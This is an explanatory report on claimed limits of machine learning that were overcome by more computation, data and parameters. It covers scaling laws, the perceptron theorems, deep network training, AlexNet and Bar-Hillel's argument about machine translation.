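# Claimed barriers in machine learning that fell to scale: the cases, the evidence and the limits of forecasting from them

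## What counts as a barrier, as scale and as a new idea

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that had learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, beat the reigning world champions. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had expected such a long game to require a new kind of learning algorithm, but OpenAI succeeded mainly by running an existing one at a much larger scale.

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from examples or experience instead of following hand-written rules. A claimed barrier is a published statement that a capability is out of reach of current methods or would need a new idea, and the field's history contains many of them. Some fell once researchers had more scale, meaning more computation, data and parameters for training or running a model. Others fell to a new idea, and some still stand. How a case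 is classified depends a good deal on how these terms are defined.

### Training a neural network

A neural network makes predictions through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or a code for each piece of a text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them on. The multipliers are the network's parameters, which start out random and are adjusted during training.

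To train a language model, a program gives the network a stretch of text and hides what comes next. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The program then computes an error, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Backpropagation calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and moves to the next stretch of text.

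Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an estimate that is still standard. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes about six per parameter per token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of a review commissioned by governments.

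A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next token across a large general body of text. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked, with no worked example to copy. The computation a model uses to answer is called test-time compute. A model can use more of it by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, or by making many attempts and keeping one. A developer in 2026 can therefore scale pretraining, reinforcement learning or test-time compute, whereas an argument about "scaling" from 2020 is usually about pretraining.

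### Three claims that sound alike

"AI can't do X" may mean that current systems fail at X, that current methods will fail at X at any practical size, or that no system of this kind can do X. People often switch between these meanings, but different evidence refutes each one.

A statement that current systems fail at a task is an observation. For example, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the finding that general-purpose models that excel in complex settings still fail at counting objects. One existing system that counts reliably would refute this, and a better prompt might too. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the essayist Gwern Branwen repeats an old warning that samples of a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

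The claim about practical size is a prediction. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes one from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. To refute such a prediction, someone has to scale up the same method on a budget somebody can afford and get X. A failure at the next size up doesn't confirm it, because the largest practical size keeps growing. The largest runs of 2025 used some 300 times the compute of GPT-3. Few people who make such predictions say how large a system they have in mind.

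Transformer also describes researchers who believe that large language models, because of their structure, can never represent the world as humans do. This is a claim of impossibility, so a single large language model that did so would refute it, whatever its cost or training. In practice, people then argue about whether the system is really a large language model, or whether it really represents the world as humans do. A mathematical proof can establish that something is impossible, but only for the class of systems it covers.

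If an existing system of the relevant kind does X, all three claims are false. Success with a new architecture can refute "no neural network can do X" without refuting the narrower claim that the networks of the day would never have managed it, which may well have been right. An observed failure is weak evidence for anything beyond itself, and it becomes a claimed barrier only when someone predicts that it will persist or claims that success is impossible.

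### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or parameters grow. The simplest form is

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found b ≈ 0.05 for compute that goes to the best mix of model size and data. The shape of the network hardly mattered: they could change the ratio of width to depth forty-fold and move the loss only slightly.

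If b = 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by 21%, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by the same proportion but requires more additional compute than the one before.

Some of the loss will never go away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues left this floor out of their formula, while noting that the trend must level off eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in:

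L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The next term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the last is the loss added by finite training data. With the floor in the formula, a gain of 11% applies only to the loss above E. Adding the floor also changes the fitted exponent, so 0.05 is best treated as an illustrative value.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the difference to Kaplan's group using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their conclusion, they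 trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is only one pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, but much of the improvement seems to have come from dividing the same compute better between model size and data, which is neither more compute nor a new kind of system.

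The correction also moved a predicted ceiling. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best performance there. The contradiction arose because their recipe added data too slowly as models grew. It mostly disappears if data and model size grow together, and the largest training runs now use about a hundred times as many operations as the predicted ceiling.

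The working rule in 2026 is still to balance model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, but says developers often go far above this to get a small model that is cheap to run. The exact numbers are less settled than the general pattern. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating any exponent as universal, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

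No one fully knows why the scaling-law lines are straight. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question open. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues present what they describe as the first theory to predict the exponents of real language models from measurable properties of text. The theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and they tested it on two datasets. Extrapolation to much larger models still relies mostly on the lines having held so far.

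Whether scaling laws still hold is in dispute. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, called them "broken" in February 2026, in The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*. Nine months later OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. Raschka (2026) concluded that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That seems right for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code. But the graph plots loss against time, and compute, data and methods all changed over the period, so it can't be used to estimate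 the exponent b.

Scaling laws describe a model's loss rather than the abilities that claimed barriers are about. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen used the formula to estimate that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, but he said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do.

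### Moravec, Sutton and the scaling hypothesis

The argument that researchers underrate raw computation is much older than scaling laws. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer, needed 160 seconds for one, which made it more than a million times slower. A separate estimate from the number of neurons in the brain also gave a shortfall of about a million. Moravec thought this shortage was distorting the whole field by driving researchers to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people designing perfect aircraft without an engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He expected the falling price of electronics to bring human-equivalent power down to a million dollars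 in about ten years, but no human-level machine existed in 1986.

A reply from the same month survives in a Stanford computer file labelled with the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) accepts that the shortest path may include a million-fold increase in computing power, but sees no guarantee that current ideas would suffice even with a billion-fold one. That is close to a cautious form of the claim about practical size. The reply also contains a good test. If computing power were all that was missing, someone should already have been able to show computer vision working slowly, since by Moravec's own figures a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or under two days.

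The test is weaker for systems that learn. Moravec was counting the computation needed to run a mind, but a neural network needs far more computation to learn its program than to run it, and waiting two days for an answer doesn't replace that training.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the case from history. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rested it on four observations:

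1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it levels off, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

Sutton's cases are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. All four are successes. He doesn't count the times when a general method with plenty of computation failed, so the essay is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it holds.

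The thesis is also narrower than many readers think. Sutton argues that general methods work best in the end, but not that we already have the ones we need. His own examples needed new methods: hidden Markov models in speech, self-play in Go and convolution in vision. Convolution even builds in a little human knowledge, that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in an image. One can accept all four observations and still think that today's language models are the wrong general method, and The Indian Express describes Sutton himself as a critic of scaling them.

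In the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen set out after GPT-3, "once we find a scalable architecture" we can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale. Even the strong form depends on an idea, because someone must first find the scalable architecture.

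He explains why prediction might be enough by describing the errors a model still has to fix as it improves. A random guesser needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. By then the remaining errors are things like confusing "he" with "she", which adds less than 0.02 bits per character on average, or losing track of who in a story is dead. On this view, a model can only remove the last of the loss by getting reasoning and common sense right, so an 11% improvement late in training could matter more than a large one early on.

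Branwen admitted that the argument had long struck him as too much like a magic trick. He thought the necessary text might not exist, the models might have to be impossibly large, or the architecture might be unable to learn abstraction at any size. GPT-3 persuaded him otherwise, but a good result at one size doesn't show what will happen at a larger one. In 2022 he predicted that the largest vision models would also become robust to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool them, but in a 2025 note he described this as "not yet proven".

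### Three verdicts

Each fallen barrier gets one of three verdicts. *Scale alone* means the method that someone had called insufficient succeeded once it was scaled up. *Scale with adjustments* means the same basic method succeeded with more scale plus better data, better prompts or small technical changes. *New method that scales* means success needed a new architecture or training method, which then improved with scale. In that last case, whoever said a new idea was necessary was right, even if the idea was simpler than expected.

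The borders between these categories are not sharp. Branwen thought that older recurrent networks would probably have done what GPT-3 did, and that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, mostly saved computation. If so, it is unclear whether the transformer counts as a new method or an adjustment. A useful test is whether the old method, without the change, would have achieved most of the same result at a size people could afford, but usually nobody has run that experiment.

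In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found that newer data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. These figures may not carry over to larger runs or harder tests, because the tests were easy and the runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the compute in the largest training runs. The results do suggest that models described as "the same method, only bigger" were often also trained on much better data.

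Effective compute, a common unit, hides the difference between scale and new ideas. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Because each idea is treated as a multiplier on compute, every idea looks like scale. Epoch AI (2025) uses the unit in *GATE*, an economic model of automation, and acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. The verdicts in this report therefore use actual compute and count the ideas separately.

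Judging each case requires answering four questions: who claimed what and when, what removed the barrier, what else changed in the same years, and what was left unsolved. The exact wording of a claim matters because it separates a remark about current systems from a prediction. Other changes matter because data, hardware and methods tend to improve together, and clean comparisons are rare. Unsolved problems matter because a system can pass the agreed test and still lack the ability it was meant to measure.

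## Training deep networks by backpropagation, 1969–2012

By the late 1960s perhaps a hundred research groups were experimenting with the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at MIT, had worked on such machines for years and thought people were more excited about them than their understanding justified. In *Perceptrons* (1969) they proved that these machines could not do some tasks that look simple, and many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The theorems are correct, but they are too narrow to support that conclusion.

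### What the theorems cover

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Programmers call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". With weights w₁ and w₂, the four possible inputs give four conditions:

- Neither input is on, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ θ
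- Only the first is on, so the answer is yes: w₁ > θ
- Only the second is on, so the answer is yes: w₂ > θ
- Both are on, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so more training or a faster computer would not help.

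Adding one unit between input and output solves the problem. This hidden unit, h, switches on only when both inputs are on (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5), and the output is "yes" when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert studied slightly more powerful machines, with a layer of fixed detectors in front of the weighted sum. Adding a detector for "both inputs on" is enough to solve XOR, so they asked how many inputs a single detector would have to cover as the task grew. Yuxi Liu's guide to the book's theorems gives the result for parity, which extends XOR to many inputs by testing whether an odd number of them are on. At least one detector must be connected to every input. The weights can also become very large. For 20 inputs, the largest must be at least 2¹⁹ (about half a million) times the gap between a "yes" total and a "no" total.

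A related proof applies the XOR contradiction to the question of whether all the parts of a drawing are connected. Minsky and Papert restricted each detector to a small patch and considered a long figure that starts out disconnected. Changing its left end connects it and so does changing its right end, but changing both disconnects it again. No detector covers both ends, so the two changes add to the total independently. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

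All these proofs assume that only the final layer learns. With a trainable hidden layer, parity doesn't need large weights. A network with n inputs can compute it using n hidden units, where the first switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are. Each hidden unit is connected to every input, which the theorem requires and an ordinary neural network allows.

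### The conjecture about larger networks

In the 1969 book, Minsky and Papert also reported that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder, and that making the system larger or running it longer seldom helped much. This was a fair description of experiments in the 1960s. It became a claimed barrier when they extended it to the multilayer networks that researchers trained by backpropagation in the 1980s.

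Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that *Perceptrons* had misleadingly presented one-layer machines as central to the neural-network approach. But he also wrote that networks "scale very badly". He thought the new work might be built on quicksand, because it consisted of toy problems and nobody had shown that its performance would hold up at a realistic size.

Papert's main example was an experiment in which a network with a hidden layer needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn the four cases of XOR. XOR combines two tasks, answering "yes" to one-zero and "yes" to zero-one, and each is much easier to learn alone than the two are together. Papert feared that this added difficulty would grow when a single network had to learn many things at once. He and Minsky had proved that it could grow without limit in perceptrons. For instance, a perceptron can easily check whether region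 A of a picture contains more black points than region C, or whether region B does, but checking both at once requires detectors that cover more and more points as the picture grows.

This proof also fails for multilayer networks, which can do the two comparisons separately and combine the answers. Papert held that optimists should assume new networks had such drawbacks until someone showed otherwise. That is a reasonable standard for a mathematician, but it would have ruled out most of what later worked, because researchers learned how large networks behave mainly by building them.

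Papert also rejected faster computers as an explanation for the revival of neural networks. He said the recent demonstrations ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was probably right, since people had lacked a good way to train hidden layers, and a task as small as XOR did not need greater scale. But demonstrations that small also gave little evidence about what a network a million times larger would do.

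### Why researchers gave up on depth

Backpropagation worked for many tasks in the 1980s, but networks with many layers were very hard to train. Researchers had three main explanations, all of which seemed to imply that more computation wouldn't help.

One claimed barrier was that training would get stuck. Backpropagation shows only which small changes to a network's weights would reduce its error, so training can end in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better settings exist elsewhere. This view was common in machine learning. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the main developers of deep networks, recalled in a 2015 review that it had helped to turn researchers away from neural networks in the late 1990s.

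Another explanation for the difficulty of training deep networks was the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in his 1991 thesis. Backpropagation calculates an early layer's effect on the error by multiplying together the slopes of all the layers after it. The standard S-shaped unit of the time, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a slope of at most one quarter. If the weights are around one, ten such layers shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. The early layers then hardly learn, and adding layers shrinks the gradient further.

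The remaining worry was overfitting. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit every example, including errors and chance patterns in the data, and then do badly on anything new. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued in 1992 that the feedforward networks of their day were largely inadequate for difficult problems of perception, regardless of hardware, because learning without strong built-in structure would need too many examples.

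In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method that seemed to overcome the difficulty of training deep networks. They first trained one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned to model the raw images, its outputs became the data for the next layer, and so on up the network. They then adjusted the whole network together. The layer-by-layer training gave the parameters sensible starting values for backpropagation, and because it needed no labels, it also seemed promising where labelled data was scarce. For a few years many researchers thought that deep networks needed this kind of pretraining.

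### Handwritten digits, 2010

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, wondered whether plain deep networks really failed or "just need more training time". One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had worked with Hochreiter on vanishing gradients. The team noted that the deep networks successfully trained by backpropagation either used pretraining or had few free parameters because many connections shared weights. Nobody seemed to have tried a very large plain network, which could take weeks or months to train on an ordinary processor.

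They used a graphics card, a chip for drawing video-game images that does many simple calculations at once. It ran backpropagation about 40 times faster. The task was MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained five networks from random starting weights, without pretraining:

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Training time (hours) |
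|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 |

The best network got 35 of 10,000 digits wrong (0.35%). The previous record was 0.39%, set by a method that used layer-by-layer pretraining. That four-digit difference is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it was clearly no worse, which refutes the claim that pretraining was necessary for this task. Without the graphics card, the best run would have taken about six months. A year later, the same group lowered the error to 0.31% with a committee of such networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

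The researchers used the same units as LeCun's group had in 1998, with a maximum slope of about 1.14 instead of one quarter. The error signal therefore faded much less on its way back through the layers, which shows that vanishing gradients depended partly on the formula chosen for the units. The network with nine hidden layers did slightly worse than the one with four, although it had more weights. The gap was only three misclassified digits and may be due to chance, but there was no sign that adding layers alone would keep improving the results.

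To keep the network from memorising the training images, a program slightly rotated, stretched and sheared every digit before each pass through the training set, and added wobbles that imitate the movements of hand muscles. The network had 200 weights per original image but was rarely trained on the same image twice. Deforming images puts some human knowledge about handwriting into the system, but the earlier record, an error rate of 0.40% set in 2003, had also relied on it. The 2010 work differed mostly in the size of its networks and the speed of training.

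### ImageNet, 2012

Recognising objects in photographs is much harder than recognising tidy grey digits. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton on the network now known as AlexNet, most vision researchers still believed that a system for photographs had to be carefully designed by hand. In a prologue to a later reprint, the three recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

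ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in a thousand categories, many as specific as a single breed or type. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and three ordinary ones. It had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. In the 2012 contest, the correct label was missing from the five best guesses of a variant of AlexNet for 15.3% of the images, a measure called top-5 error. The runner-up's top-5 error was 26.2%.

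In the same prologue, the three researchers said that people had wrongly concluded from the 1980s that learning a deep network from random weights was too difficult, when the networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". This is the winners' own account, and it suggests that scale alone produced the result, but their paper credits a mix of causes.

In "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked the rectified linear unit as the most important new feature of their architecture. This unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is one for all positive inputs. Networks with these units trained several times faster than networks with the older saturating units, and the researchers said they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

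Overfitting remained a serious problem even with 1.2 million photographs. The team cut random patches out of each image and mirrored them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to each other. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in a layer with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The network overfitted substantially if either measure was left out, and without the random patches the team would have needed a much smaller network.

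The other changes had small measured effects. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and letting the regions that the network summarises overlap lowered it by 0.3. Using two graphics cards and twice as many pattern detectors per convolutional layer lowered it by 1.2. Each of these reductions is far smaller than the network's 10.9-point lead over the runner-up, which suggests that most of the gain came from training a large convolutional network on a large dataset. The paper gives no results for the same network trained without rectified linear units or dropout but for longer and on more photographs.

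Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made a forecast as well: their results would improve if they simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

### Much deeper networks

That forecast was right about the direction, but simply adding layers soon stopped working. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an overview of the field, better starting weights and layers that rescale the signals had mostly dealt with vanishing gradients by 2015, and networks with tens of layers could learn. But beyond a certain depth, accuracy got worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) showed that deeper plain networks had a higher error even on their training images. Overfitting can't have been the cause, because an overfitted network does well on the images it was trained on.

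The result is odd because a deeper network can always imitate a shallower one by copying its layers and having the additional layers pass their input along unchanged. Training failed to find this solution. That failure resembles the old worry about getting stuck more closely than anything in the 2010 or 2012 results.

He and colleagues changed what each group of layers has to learn. Instead of producing its output from scratch, a group computes a correction F(x), and the network adds it to the input:

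y = x + F(x)

The group of layers can easily pass its input along unchanged by making F(x) zero. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 lets the error signal travel back without fading. With these residual connections, the researchers trained a 152-layer network that was more accurate than shallower ones and needed less computation than VGG, an earlier network with far fewer layers. Their entry in the 2015 ImageNet contest had an error of 3.57%, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019).

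Residual connections were a new idea, although a very simple one. Without them, adding layers made the networks worse, so a larger budget would not have improved the old design, at least if it was used to add depth.

### Memorisation and double descent

The work on digits and photographs got around the memorisation objection without refuting it. The AlexNet team estimated that labelling a photograph with one of a thousand categories supplies about 10 bits of information. The full training set therefore supplied about 12 million bits, far too few to determine the network's 60 million parameters, so the team enlarged the data artificially and used dropout.

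In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that as a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. Classical theory predicted only the first fall and the rise, which it attributed to the model starting to fit noise. The error peaks when the model is just about large enough to fit all its training examples. At that size there are very few ways to fit them, and these are usually very irregular. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern image networks, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong.

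So having more parameters than examples doesn't by itself stop a network from generalizing. Overfitting is still a real problem, though, and the AlexNet team had good reason to fight it. The finding dates from 2019, so it couldn't have guided anyone in 2012, when researchers persisted with large networks because they worked.

### The verdict

This barrier fell to scale, with some adjustments to the method. The method that succeeded in 2012 was backpropagation through a convolutional network, both of which were over twenty years old. The layer-by-layer pretraining that many had thought essential in 2006 turned out to be unnecessary.

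The relative importance of scale and adjustments to the method varied with the task. Scale accounts almost entirely for the progress on handwritten digits. The adjustments mattered more for photographs, though more computation might have replaced some of them. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade, or 1.6 to 2 times a year. A unit that trains several times faster is therefore equivalent to roughly two to four years of hardware progress. Dropout is harder to convert into years of hardware progress because it replaced labelled data. Networks of a hundred layers or more needed residual connections, so the people who expected to need a new idea were right about those networks.

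Minsky and Papert were also right about XOR. A one-layer network can't compute it at any size, and training hidden layers removed that barrier. They wrongly expected the multilayer networks of the 1980s to fail at realistic sizes, but nobody could have tested this in 1988. At the growth rate that Cireşan and colleagues give, the same money bought between 60,000 and 16 million times more computing power in 2012 than in 1988.

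AlexNet could assign a photograph to one of a thousand categories, but it couldn't describe how the objects were related or what was happening. It also depended on human labels for all 1.2 million training images, which ImageNet's creators had paid people online to provide.

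## Machine translation and the need for world knowledge

Doubts about deep networks were mostly about training them, but the best-known doubt about machine translation was that a translator has to know things about the world that the text doesn't mention. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, had started work on translation at MIT in 1951, when almost nobody else was studying it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of three million dollars that year. Many of them believed they would soon have a working system. He thought their goal, fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's, was out of reach.

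### The box in the pen

His argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, and rests on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator will nearly always need a different word for each. The argument runs as follows:

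1. Anyone who knows enough English sees at once that the box was in a playpen.
2. Readers see this because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. The story doesn't give the sizes.
3. No computer has this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program supplies it.
4. Supplying it for every such sentence would take a "universal encyclopedia", which is an absurd thing to ask for.
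5. Sentences like this occur at least sometimes in the texts people want translated.
6. A machine therefore can't match a qualified translator unless a human editor corrects its output.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Bar-Hillel defended it by pointing out that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. On the fifth step, he admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, though he expected few of them in some scientific texts.

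Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, took the opposing view that the words around an ambiguous word settle its meaning if one looks at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that a machine could have the whole book in memory and still be unable to choose the right meaning.

Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how strong his claim was. In the appendix, he wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could make the choice, but he limited his conclusion to the foreseeable future. In the main survey, he called the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Yet he also remarked there that machines would never consistently translate well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". That remark leaves open the possibility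 that learning machines could succeed, which his stronger wording rules out.

Bar-Hillel saw no promise in statistics. Some groups wanted to print the most frequent translation of each ambiguous word and accept that about 5% of a text would be wrong. He thought this dangerous because the output would read smoothly and readers might not notice the mistakes. He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities resolved. A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and its designers would think they had nearly finished. The remaining choices would take many times more effort than the earlier ones, and he expected a few percent to remain unresolved no matter how much work was done.

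### A billion words and simple programs

Researchers eventually got around the need for an encyclopedia, starting with programs that contained no facts about boxes or pens and learned only from word patterns. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes an attempt to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before designing a better algorithm, Banko and Brill tested how existing ones performed when trained on much more text.

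Banko and Brill's task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program picks from a short list by looking at nearby words, as it would to choose between two meanings of "pen". But this task is much more practical, because well-edited text already contains the right answers and nobody has to label examples by hand. Earlier work on the task had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, and tested on a separate million words from the Wall Street Journal.

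In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill compared four methods of learning which of two easily confused words belongs in a gap in a sentence. Three methods used many clues from the surrounding words, while the simplest used only the words immediately before and after the gap and chose the answer that had appeared most often between them in the training text. For all four, each tenfold increase in training text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Accuracy for "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

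These gains were larger than the differences between methods. Banko and Brill compared five learners in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, and found that the worst one trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The simple lookup method went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion, so the many published comparisons on small collections were little help in choosing which method to scale up. Accuracy seems to be levelling off in one of the companion paper's graphs, which stops at a million words and uses a linear rather than a logarithmic axis.

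More text helped only when the labels were right. Banko and Brill also trained ten programs on a million labelled words, then used them to label further text wherever all ten agreed. With about 100 million words, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2%. With 500 million, it fell to 95.9%, slightly below where it had started.

They then examined the mistakes that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that the learner had never seen in training, so more text might help. In another 42%, the nearby words weren't enough to determine the right choice, which might depend on distant parts of the sentence or on its meaning. More text would not fix these mistakes if the learner kept using the same kinds of clues. Bar-Hillel had predicted that some cases like these would remain, although he had not expected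 simple statistics to handle so many others.

### Stupid backoff

Statistical translation applied the same approach to whole sentences. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, the probability of e as a piece of English, comes from a language model. Researchers estimate the second, the probability that e would be translated as f, from texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. Only the second factor needs translated text, so researchers could train the language model on more English as the web grew. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained such models at Google on up to two trillion tokens, about two thousand times as much text as Banko and Brill had used.

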